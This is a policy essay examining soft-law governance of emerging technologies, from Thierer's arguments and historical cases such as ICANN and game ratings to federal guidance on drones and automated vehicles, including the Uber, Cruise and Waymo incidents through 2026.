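*Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020) made more of a case for soft law on its merits. Thierer was responding to supporters of responsible innovation, who want developers to anticipate ethical problems before they release a product widely. According to the Mercatus Center summary, he argued that most such problems cannot be known until people use the technology, but he thought soft law could reconcile the two views. It gives academics, officials and advocacy groups some say over how a technology develops, while the developer remains free to release it.

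### Why the movement expected hard law to fail

Thierer (2022) made the argument most compactly in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The paper begins with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law can. Marchant had used the term in the title of a 2011 book he edited with two colleagues.

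In the 2020 article, Thierer argues that the pacing problem has a supply side and a demand side. On the supply side, progress in chips, sensors, software or networks speeds up progress in the others. He cites the consulting firm Deloitte's claim that technologies with two-year cycles could now become obsolete in six months. On the demand side, people who have enjoyed one new product expect a better one soon, and a government will struggle to take such products away from them. The 2022 report adds that new technologies compete for legislators' attention, so that by the time Congress begins to understand one problem, a more pressing one has replaced it on the agenda.

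Technologies also converge, which makes it hard to say which rules apply. When people used telephones only for calls, a regulator could write rules for telephones. A smartphone is also a camera, a map, a shop and a television, but congressional committees and federal agencies still divide up their work much as they did before these technologies converged.

Congress's weakness is the most important part of the argument, because a capable legislature could address the other difficulties. Thierer says Congress lacks expert staff, and that many members like to hand hard decisions to agencies and then blame them for the results. A Deloitte survey found that agencies had never updated about two-thirds of federal regulations. Congress had also failed for years to pass a law on automated vehicles, despite general agreement that the country needed one. Thierer expected AI bills to fail too.

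If a country manages to pass strict rules, companies can move to another one, which Thierer calls innovation arbitrage. In the United States, the First Amendment is a further obstacle to regulating social media. Courts had quickly relied on it to block Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate speech. He concludes that soft law is already filling the gap that formal law leaves.

Much of this description is persuasive, and people outside the movement share it. Brookings, for example, argues that regulation takes too much time and procedure for governments to address AI's effects swiftly. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A regulation that nobody has updated may still work well. Thierer also listed the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act among the AI bills that had not advanced, although Congress had enacted a closely related measure in January 2021. That law coordinates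 federal research and does not regulate companies, so it does little to refute his prediction, but Congress was slightly more active than he suggested.

It is harder to get from the description to a recommendation. If Congress cannot act in time, either soft law or nothing will govern a new technology, at least for a while. A case for soft law still needs a reason to prefer it to nothing, and not everyone in the free-market camp has one. When Huddleston argued for soft law partly on the ground that regulators could not keep up, the Competitive Enterprise Institute answered that for many people this was "a feature rather than a bug". It quoted the technology writer Kevin Maney on fantasy sports betting sites, which had grown too big to shut down easily because officials had been slow to notice them. On this view, the pacing problem protects innovation, and faster governance would weaken that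 protection.

Thierer concedes in 2020 that soft law can also fall behind, and says that if all else fails, governments can at least educate the public about a technology's risks.

Thierer often forecasts and recommends in the same passage. The 2022 report says that the age of soft law is "upon us" for better or worse, and recommends embracing it. Thierer announced the report under the same title on the Technology Liberation Front blog (2022), where he predicted that soft law would become the dominant approach to AI even as proposals for regulation multiplied. By August he was urging people there to think harder about how to improve soft law. If Congress passed a comprehensive AI statute, his forecast would be wrong, but he might still be right that voluntary codes would have worked better.

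### What "second-best" concedes

In his 2022 report, Thierer calls soft law "our second-best option", meaning second to traditional governance, which he considers difficult and unlikely for fast-moving technologies. He says some serious risks need government oversight, some sectors need a clear national framework, and Congress should take the lead on both. His argument here is that Congress will probably not pass a good statute in time, not that voluntary codes would be better than one.

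He had used the phrase for disappointed deregulators in 2020. The 2022 report also applies it to film and video game ratings, which industry adopted while the First Amendment blocked most legislation. Ratings were the second choice, after a law, of the politicians who wanted restrictions. Soft law can therefore attract both people who want more regulation and people who want less, as long as neither group can get its way. Either group's support may not last if Congress becomes able to pass laws.

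Thierer also concedes that critics who think more formal law will be necessary are right in many instances. He cites as one of them the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who had criticised the cycle of soft law proposals for AI. He further concedes that some technologies call for immediate regulation and perhaps prohibition, and that "existential risks" deserve regulators' attention before other concerns, but he does not say whether AI poses such a risk. The report treats AI as one more field in which legislation has stalled and soft law is likely to prevail.

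Thierer's list of harms that might justify precaution had also changed. The 2016 wording suggests that a harm should meet all the conditions. His 2022 report quotes a version from *Evasive Entrepreneurs* that joins the conditions with "or" and adds direct threats to life and limb. Read literally, this version would justify precaution for any machine that can kill someone, including a car. Thierer cannot have meant that, because the same report recommends soft law for automated vehicles. Still, the later wording makes it easier to argue for precaution.

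The movement relies on Marchant's work on soft law, though he describes soft law as second-best. Thierer quotes him as saying that emerging technologies are "wicked problems" with no single optimal solution, and that governing them will take a collection of second-best strategies. Marchant and Thierer agree that legislation is too slow and that soft law is worth using now.

Marchant and Thierer differ on what they would choose if legislation were quick. Writing for the Carnegie Council, Marchant allows that "we might ideally prefer hard law approaches" and objects mainly to waiting for them. In most of his work, Thierer's ideal is a legal default of freedom to innovate. Marchant is therefore more interested in whether companies comply with soft law. He and Gutierrez concluded from their survey of AI programmes that soft law is more effective when someone outside government can credibly enforce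 it and when people regard it as legitimate. By Marchant's standard, a code that changes nobody's behaviour is a failure, though a defender of permissionless innovation may see it as harmless or even ideal.

### Domain names, game ratings and web labels

The best evidence for soft law in Thierer's 2020 article comes from the domain name system, which connects memorable names to the numerical addresses computers use. A small group of university computer scientists originally managed its central records. In the late 1990s NTIA arranged for a new private non-profit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over the work under a government contract. The government wrote in 1998 that its role should end as soon as practical, but this took eighteen years, including two years of international multistakeholder negotiations over the terms. The contract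 expired on September 30, 2016, and ICANN has managed the system without American government control since then.

The system has remained open and reliable through enormous growth, which Thierer reasonably calls an achievement. He also reports the criticisms that ICANN is a private body with a monopoly and that governments still influence it through an advisory committee. That committee held up Amazon's application for the .amazon domain for several years because the name also belongs to a region of South America.

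Domain names are an unusually easy case for voluntary governance because everybody benefits from using the same directory. Website owners who leave the directory mostly harm themselves, since visitors can no longer find their sites. Companies had less reason to follow privacy codes because they could often make more money by ignoring them.

Content ratings are a harder test of soft law. Hollywood censored itself under the Hays Code, then replaced it with a ratings system in 1968. Lawmakers later held hearings on violent video games and proposed restricting children's access to them, and the industry responded in 1994 by founding the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). The board rates each game by age and describes its content. The leading console makers agreed to build in controls that let parents block games above a chosen age rating. Courts later struck down state laws restricting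 sales to children, and the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2011. Ratings have been the main form of governance for video games ever since.

Thierer calls the film and game ratings relatively effective "at least in terms of longevity, visibility, and adaptability". Those criteria measure whether a scheme survives and whether people know about it, not how many children the ratings keep away from violent games. He acknowledges that people still debate how effective the ratings are.

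Similar labels for websites failed. In 1995 the World Wide Web Consortium launched the Platform for Internet Content Selection, a technical standard that let browsers filter sites by their labels. Microsoft, AOL, British Telecom and others founded the Internet Content Rating Association in 1999. It asked website owners to describe their own content using a common vocabulary, so that parents could set a filter to block what they objected to.

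Few site owners labelled their sites. In a 2009 paper on the failure, Phil Archer explained why this ruined the scheme even for parents who wanted to use it. A filter cannot tell unlabelled sites apart, so it has to block or allow them all. With so few sites labelled, parents would lose most of the web if they blocked the rest and have almost no protection if they allowed them. The owner of a harmless site therefore had little reason to add a label, because the filter was impractical for almost everyone. P3P, the privacy standard, later failed in much the same way.

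The number of things to rate was part of the difference. Professional studios release a limited number of films and games, whereas the web had countless pages that changed constantly. The game industry also had a few companies that controlled how nearly every game reached its users and were willing to enforce the ratings, while no company had that kind of control over the web.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

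Cybersecurity gave the movement an example of private enforcement that seemed to work without much law behind it. Thierer relies on the economist Eli Dourado, who documented how internet providers, domain registrars and hosting companies set rules for one another and punish those who break them. They also share information about attacks with universities and specialist response teams. By comparison, Thierer considers the 2003 federal statute against spam largely ineffective. His account describes who does this work but includes no figures on whether attacks became less frequent or less harmful.

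The best-known voluntary document in the field is the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes standards and has little power to punish anyone. NIST published the framework in early 2014, after President Obama ordered work on the security of critical infrastructure in 2013, and released a revised version in April 2018. It collects standards, guidelines and practices that an organisation can use to manage its risks. Thierer notes that insurers encouraged companies to use the framework by offering lower premiums, and made good security practice a condition of some policies against cyberattacks.

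In May 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which made the voluntary framework mandatory for federal agencies in managing their own risks. Thierer mentions the order because it also began a consultation on automated attacks, but he does not discuss this requirement.

Some states gave legal protection to businesses that followed the framework. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another recognised standard. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. In the same year, Connecticut protected businesses that met such standards from punitive damages. Companies in these states may still ignore these standards, but they lose this protection if they do.

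This complicates the claim that soft law replaces hard law. Voluntary work made legislation easier, because NIST had already written technical security rules with industry's help and the legislatures did not have to. The statutes also gained some of the flexibility that the movement attributes to soft law. Ohio's statute gives businesses a year to conform when NIST publishes a revision, so the legal standard can change without a new vote.

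### The lessons Thierer drew

Thierer ended the 2020 article with general lessons, several of which limit his own recommendation. He thinks soft law is more likely to produce lasting results for technical matters, such as domain names and security standards, than for "amorphous" values such as privacy and online safety. People who disagree about what privacy means will probably not settle the question in a multistakeholder meeting, though he adds that they will find it hard to settle in a statute too.

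Game ratings are a partial exception. How much violence a child should see is a contested question of values, yet the industry's scheme lasted. It did not need agreement on the answer because it gave parents information and let them decide. The console makers could also enforce it. This suggests that whether someone can enforce a code matters at least as much as whether its subject is technical.

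Thierer sees an uncomfortable irony in soft law's reliance on powerful companies. The movement likes soft law because it is decentralised, yet ICANN and the game ratings both needed concentrated private power to work. A market with many small competitors may be healthier in other ways, but no company in it can make the others follow a code.

Thierer also warns that hard law can crowd out soft law. His example is the Broadband Internet Technical Advisory Group, which engineers and companies founded in 2010 to give neutral advice on how internet providers manage traffic. It issued many reports, but the long political fight over net neutrality regulation overshadowed them. He suggests that the group might have been more visible and effective without that fight. That is possible, though a quieter debate might also have left fewer people interested in its advice.

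In other cases hard law encouraged voluntary action. The game industry founded its rating board because legislators were threatening to act. Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post, allowed platforms to moderate content under their own rules. Thierer acknowledges that soft law often develops in the shadow of hard law. Whether a proposed law helps or harms a voluntary code probably depends on whether companies think they can still avoid the law by improving the code.

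Thierer's remaining lessons concern negotiations. Inviting more participants makes a process more representative but agreement harder, and open meetings build trust but discourage frankness. He recommends allowing some private bargaining while keeping the main proceedings and decisions public. He thinks participants should have something at stake and should avoid extreme demands. His advice does not address the problem privacy groups had faced in the facial recognition talks, where companies could do well without any agreement.

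### When advice becomes a threat

The oldest example of soft law in Thierer's article, the FCC's informal pressure on broadcasters, is also the least voluntary. The First Amendment restricted what the FCC could do about radio and television programmes it disliked, so the agency wrote letters to broadcasters asking about them. Broadcasters needed an FCC licence to stay in business, and although the agency hardly ever revoked one, the possibility was often enough to change what went on air. People in the industry called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". Officials applied similar pressure in speeches, and the FCC extracted concessions from companies that needed its approval to merge.

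Thierer finds a milder form of this at the Food and Drug Administration, which prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of every page of its guidance on medical device cybersecurity. Companies tend to follow such recommendations anyway to avoid the agency's attention. In his view, older agencies with broad powers usually steer more and expect more obedience. He does not answer the question he raised about the FTC, where advice becomes a threat, because he says it is beyond the scope of his paper.

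If every company adopts an agency's recommended practices, voluntary governance may have succeeded, or the companies may have been afraid to refuse. The two cases look the same from outside, so a high rate of compliance does not show that a code was voluntary. A movement that distrusts regulators cannot easily leave open whether it was.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks the risk is serious enough to keep government out of most soft law. Its reply to Huddleston draws on Wayne Crews, a colleague who calls agency guidance "regulatory dark matter". The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it issues a binding regulation. Guidance does not go through this process, so an agency can issue a great deal of it, and companies may treat it as law although nobody outside the agency had a formal chance to object.

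The institute also rejects the idea that flexibility is always a virtue in government. It argues that societies do not give prosecutors unlimited flexibility over whom to charge because the power is too easy to abuse, and that people can go to prison for violating federal regulations too. It concludes that officials should rigorously enforce any rule that is truly necessary and leave the rest to private bodies such as trade associations and professional societies. It does accept regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and says free-market advocates might well prefer soft law to traditional rules where regulators have already caught up with a technology.

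The institute's position is more consistent than the 2018 doctrine, but it excludes many of the examples the doctrine relies on. The institute would not object to the ESRB, but would be suspicious of the Department of Transportation's vehicle guidance. The NIST framework falls between the two, because a government agency wrote it but could not threaten anyone's licence. The institute's complaint does not apply to a code that a company writes for itself without official pressure.

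Thierer's article cites several writers close to him who had similar worries. James Broughel, then at Mercatus, warned that agencies' posts on social media could become a form of "stealth regulation". Hagemann and colleagues had proposed restraints on soft law in 2018 to address the general problem. Huddleston followed this with a 2019 paper on judicial deference, the weight that courts give to an agency's own reading of the law. If judges defer to informal guidance, an agency can make it nearly binding without the usual procedure. Thierer wrote in 2020 that it remained to be seen how far judges would defer. The movement's reading list, Technology Liberation Front's *“Soft Law” & Emerging Tech Governance*, still says that soft law has "many shortcomings".

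The Trump administration tried to restrain agency guidance with two executive orders in October 2019. Executive Order 13891 required agencies to put their guidance in a searchable public database, state that it was not binding, and take public comments on the most significant documents. The other order barred them from treating failure to follow guidance as itself a violation of law. President Biden revoked both on his first day in office, January 20, 2021.

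## Drones and automated vehicles, 2015 to 2026

Drones and automated vehicles are the movement's main examples of soft law outside the internet, and both can injure people when they fail. American officials relied heavily on voluntary measures for both, but always alongside binding law. Drone pilots had to follow federal flight rules, while companies testing driverless cars were subject to recalls and lawsuits and, in some states, needed permits. Judging the voluntary measures therefore requires knowing which problems officials left to them.

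### The drone privacy code

On February 15, 2015, President Obama signed *Promoting Economic Competitiveness While Safeguarding Privacy, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties*, a memorandum on the domestic use of drones that gave NTIA 90 days to start talks on privacy. According to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*, companies, civil society groups and academics were to develop best practices on privacy, transparency and accountability for commercial and private drones. King & Spalding's *White House Releases Memorandum On Safeguarding Privacy* reports that the memorandum was coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) release of its proposed rule for small commercial drones. The administration therefore planned from the beginning to regulate flight safety but to handle privacy through negotiated best practices.

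NTIA hosted the talks and helped the parties look for compromises, but did not substitute its own judgment for theirs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and the law firm Hogan Lovells each circulated a draft, and a combined draft existed by December 2015. The participants reached agreement on May 18, 2016. According to the law firm Wiley's *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices*, the process took thirteen months and involved dozens of participants, some of whom declined to support the result.

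NTIA published the text as *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). It covers only data that identify a particular person. It recommends that operators publish a privacy policy and, where practicable, tell people beforehand when and where a drone may collect such data. An estate agent, for example, might tell a home seller, and possibly the immediate neighbours, when a drone will photograph the house. It also recommends that operators take care when flying and collecting data, limit how they use and share the data, keep them secure, and follow changes in the law.

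Most of the practices have an escape clause. Operators should make a "reasonable effort" to avoid flying over private property without consent, and should avoid continuous tracking of individuals unless they have a compelling need. The firmest provision is that operators should not use drone data without consent to decide whether someone gets a job, credit or health care, unless the rules of a particular sector expressly allow it. News organisations are exempt from all the practices and follow their own ethics codes.

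The participants also tried to keep the code from turning into law. They wrote that it did not create a legal standard of care, the test a court uses to decide whether someone has been negligent, and that legislators should not use it as a template. An appendix for hobbyists says of its guidelines, "No one is forcing you to obey them."

Supporters saw the agreement as proof that the method worked. Jules Polonetsky, who ran the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that took part, called it "a great boost for self-regulation" in the forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Group Finalizes Agreement on Best Practices for Drone Use* (2016). AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, argued, much as Thierer does, that voluntary self-governance could often be more practical and effective than slow legislation. NTIA's list of supporters includes Amazon, Intel and the Center for Democracy and Technology.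 It omits DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, which issued a separate statement.

The talks on facial recognition had collapsed a year earlier, so an agreement that some privacy groups could accept was an achievement. But the participants created no body to monitor compliance and no register of operators who had adopted the code, and no survey like the FTC's surveys of websites shows how many follow it. The FTC can act against operators who break their promises, but that power is of little use against hobbyists who never promised to follow the code.

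### The FAA's flight rules

Until 2016, anyone who wanted to fly a drone commercially in the United States generally needed an individual exemption from the FAA. A rule that took effect that August let businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without one, as long as the drones generally stayed below 400 feet, flew in daylight and remained within the pilot's sight. Pilots had to pass a test and could not fly over bystanders. The White House (2016) presented the change as opening up the airspace. It did loosen the restrictions, although the FAA made it through a binding regulation.

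The FAA regarded privacy as outside its job and left it out of the rule, which covered safety risks such as a drone falling on a crowd. The voluntary code and state laws on trespass, stalking and voyeurism covered privacy harms, such as a drone filming someone's garden. The state laws predated the code, and courts could enforce them.

This was close to what the movement had asked for. In 2013 Thierer and two Mercatus colleagues, Eli Dourado and Jerry Brito, had urged the FAA to treat the airspace as a platform for innovation, like the internet, and not impose privacy restrictions before any harm had appeared. They got what they wanted on privacy. The flight safety rule was much more permissive than before, but delivery companies still needed further approval to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA did not propose a general rule for such flights until August 2025. Brent Skorup, also then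 at Mercatus, wanted more legislation in one respect. He proposed that states lease low-level air routes above public roads to drone companies, which would require a law defining who controlled the routes.

The privacy code gave people bothered by a drone no way to find out who its operator was so that they could complain, a gap that eventually needed a binding rule. In 2021 the FAA issued a rule requiring most drones to broadcast an identification number, their location and the location of their controls. The police can use the number to get the owner's name, but the public cannot. The FAA adopted the rule mainly for safety and security, but it made drone pilots more accountable to strangers than the code could, because it also applied to pilots who had no interest in following best practices.

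### Federal guidance on automated vehicles

American law was already fairly permissive towards automated cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes federal vehicle standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But it does not approve new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lamps but include no requirements for how well a computer must drive. A company that added driving software to an ordinary car could therefore often comply with every standard.

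NHTSA used guidance to fill this gap. Its first policy, from September 2016, asked developers to send the agency a letter covering fifteen safety topics. It also raised the possibility that Congress would one day let NHTSA approve automated vehicles in advance. Thierer strongly opposed advance approval. He argued that it would cause more deaths by delaying a safer replacement for human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

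The Trump administration replaced the policy a year later with *A Vision for Safety*. NHTSA cut the list to twelve topics, dropped the idea of advance approval, and invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" instead of writing to the agency. It told them not to delay testing while they prepared one. *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, in October 2018, extended the approach to lorries and buses, and the department announced it would no longer assume that a "driver" had to be human. The fourth version, which the department and the White House issued together in January 2020, mostly set out principles for the many federal agencies with an interest in the subject.

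Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer used the vehicle guidance as a working example of soft law in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*. The guidance suited their argument because the department replaced it every year or two while Congress failed to pass legislation. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made safety assessments compulsory and restricted the states' power to regulate automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed a version. Without the guidance, the federal government would have told developers very little about driving software during those years.

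### What the companies filed

NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a notice from early 2025, describes the self-assessments, in which a company explains how it deals with the twelve topics. One is the "operational design domain", the roads, speeds and weather the system is designed for. Others include how the car detects and responds to objects, what it does if the system fails, how the company tests it, and how it behaves after a crash. The company may choose its own format and need not reveal trade secrets. NHTSA estimates that writing a self-assessment takes about 600 hours and costs about $70,600, a small amount for a company building a driverless car.

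A year after the guidance appeared, only General Motors, Ford and Waymo, Google's sister company, had filed self-assessments, according to *Few Automakers Reported On Self-Driving Car Safety To White House* (Leon, 2018). A news report reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog quoted Honda as having "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future". Slides from a June 2019 workshop published by NIST list sixteen companies that had filed. Of the 66 companies with permits to test in California, 23 had filed by about 2020, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

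In October 2024 NHTSA compiled a list of 59 companies working on automated driving in the United States and found that 27 had published a self-assessment in the previous seven years. It did not know of any that had updated the whole document. Four of the links no longer worked, and two led to a web page with no structured assessment. NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies in August 2026, including Apple, which had cancelled its car project two years before. Tesla was not in the index or among the nine companies whose dead links NHTSA had removed.

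Ensar Becic of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, told FreightWaves that some of the companies' documents were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures". The guidance gave companies no way to measure whether they had met the safety goals, and NHTSA did not evaluate or approve the documents.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, commented on an earlier notice, from October 2024. It objected that NHTSA did not ask companies how they would share data on crashes and miles driven, so outsiders could not use the self-assessments to check a company's safety claims. NHTSA replied that it was only renewing the existing programme, not revising it. The agency also said some states might consider the self-assessments when deciding whether to issue a permit,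 which means a voluntary document could influence a binding decision.

This case gives little support to the fear that agency guidance is regulation in disguise. NHTSA can order any of these companies to issue a recall, and officials strongly encouraged them to file. Fewer than half did, and Honda said publicly that it had no plans to. Companies evidently felt free to refuse, but that meant those most in need of scrutiny could refuse as easily as the others.

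### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator who was supposed to take over if anything went wrong. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross its path. It also reports that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and that the operator was looking at a phone.

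The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first among the causes and also blamed Uber for poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators. It found that Herzberg was impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

Uber had not filed a self-assessment before the crash. A compulsory one might not have saved Herzberg, because a company that failed to supervise its operators might also have written a reassuring document about them. The NTSB seems to have recognized this. It recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit an assessment, and that NHTSA determine whether the plans "include appropriate safeguards" (quoted in NHTSA 2020). The second recommendation matters more, because it would make someone outside the company responsible for finding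 the weak points.

NHTSA adopted neither. In November 2019, NTSB staff had told their board that NHTSA had no mechanism for evaluating the reports, according to the reporter Tom Krisher. When NHTSA proposed in October 2024 to renew the programme, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, supported the renewal but wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". NHTSA was free to disregard this advice because the NTSB can only make recommendations. Honda was likewise free to disregard NHTSA's advice.

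Uber filed a self-assessment after the crash. In an August 2020 update, it promised to publish more safety information, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020). It sold the self-driving business a few months later. Uber used the voluntary programme to explain its reforms, but a death and a federal investigation had prompted them.

### Arizona and California

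Uber was testing in Tempe partly because of a dispute over permits. California requires a permit to test an automated car on public roads. In December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco without one, arguing that its cars did not need one because a person was always at the wheel. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a special permit. Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Shortly before the crash, Ducey issued an order allowing cars with nobody inside, provided the company told the state that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if the system failed.

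Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey suspended Uber's testing. Permissionless innovation calls for roughly this sequence, with freedom first and intervention once a serious problem appears. But the first clear evidence of a problem can be a fatal crash, as it was here. The NTSB noted in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that, in the absence of federal standards, some states had set requirements for managing the risks of testing while many others had none.

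Arizona's approach had benefits too. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. In San Francisco, it could not charge passengers for fully driverless rides until a second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, gave permission in August 2023. If Waymo's cars were already safer than human drivers by then, California's caution probably caused some injuries. Nobody could have been confident of that in 2020, which is why the two sides argue about the burden of proof.

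California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public. The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit if it finds a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. It used this power against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was Waymo's main rival. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because Cruise had not made clear to officials that the car had dragged her.

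General Motors had been one of the first three companies to publish a self-assessment, and behaviour after a crash was one of the twelve topics. Cruise failed badly on that topic, in how the car behaved and in how the company dealt with regulators. Two days after the suspension, it stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, including in states that had not ordered it to. It then recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

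### Compulsory crash reports

Cruise had also violated a federal order. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than a hundred companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance systems. Unlike the self-assessments, these reports were compulsory. NHTSA issued the order under its power to demand information for safety investigations, and it could seek penalties from companies that ignored it. Cruise's early reports on the San Francisco crash left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

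The order supplied some of what the IIHS had found missing from the self-assessments, because crash reports record what a company's cars did rather than what the company intends to do about safety. Regulators and researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports without also knowing the number of miles driven, but they can spot patterns that a company might not disclose voluntarily.

The second Trump administration wanted faster deployment and less regulation, but it kept the order that made crash reporting compulsory. In April 2025, NHTSA said it would reduce the paperwork by removing unnecessary requirements and concentrating on critical safety information, according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*.

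### Federal policy in 2026

By the summer of 2026, NHTSA was loosening some rules for automated vehicles and preparing stricter ones. It announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under a temporary exemption. Zoox needed the exemption because its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals and do not meet standards that NHTSA wrote for human drivers. In the same announcement, NHTSA said it was revising its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The guidance had stayed the same for nine years while automated vehicles went from supervised tests to a commercial service, even though supporters had praised guidance for being easy to update.

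NHTSA was also working on the first binding standards for how well an automated car drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wanted to define the driving skills a car needs, set objective tests for each, and finish the rule before the end of Trump's term. He said a manufacturer would then "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complied. NHTSA also hoped a single national standard would replace differing state rules. Companies can therefore have reasons to want hard law, though the movement's writers tend to discuss those reasons less than the burdens of hard law.

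Incidents on the road had added to the pressure. In a letter of July 8, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. A bill introduced later that month would require minimum standards for such encounters. Another bill, again called the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state bans on automated passenger vehicles, but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described congressional action on such vehicles as unlikely that session. In September, Bode (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin complied with existing federal standards.

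On September 3, 2026, the Department of Transportation issued a national strategy for automated vehicles, which replaced its policy statements going back to 2016. The strategy creates no new obligations (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*) and leaves licensing, registration and traffic law to the states. But federal soft law had become partly a timetable for hard law, since the department listed the planned driving standards among its aims. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* described those standards as guardrails for a growing industry.

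### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo has the best evidence that an automated car can be safer than a human driver. In September 2026 the company published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). It calculated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025.

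Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison. An independent IIHS study from July reached a similar conclusion with less data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the advantage was not equal everywhere. The study's 68% and Waymo's own percentage measure different things, because Waymo counted only crashes with injuries, and neither is good evidence about deaths. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths at the human rate, too few for a reliable comparison.

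A low average can also hide situations that the cars handle badly. Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Earlier in 2026 the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway rides after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A software recall usually means that the company sends its cars an update, but the law still requires it to report the defect to NHTSA and fix it.

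The problem came back after Waymo resumed freeway service. Three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to freeways.

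The DMV acted through Waymo's existing deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), which let it restrict one company on one type of road. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. It had been offering them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto).

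### How much credit the guidance deserves

Waymo's record gives writers in the movement some reason for encouragement. NHTSA never required advance approval for automated driving software, yet Waymo, the leading company, reached an injury rate well below human drivers' rate. If Congress had created an approval process in 2016, as NHTSA suggested it might, Waymo would probably have driven fewer miles by now, and more people might have been hurt in ordinary cars.

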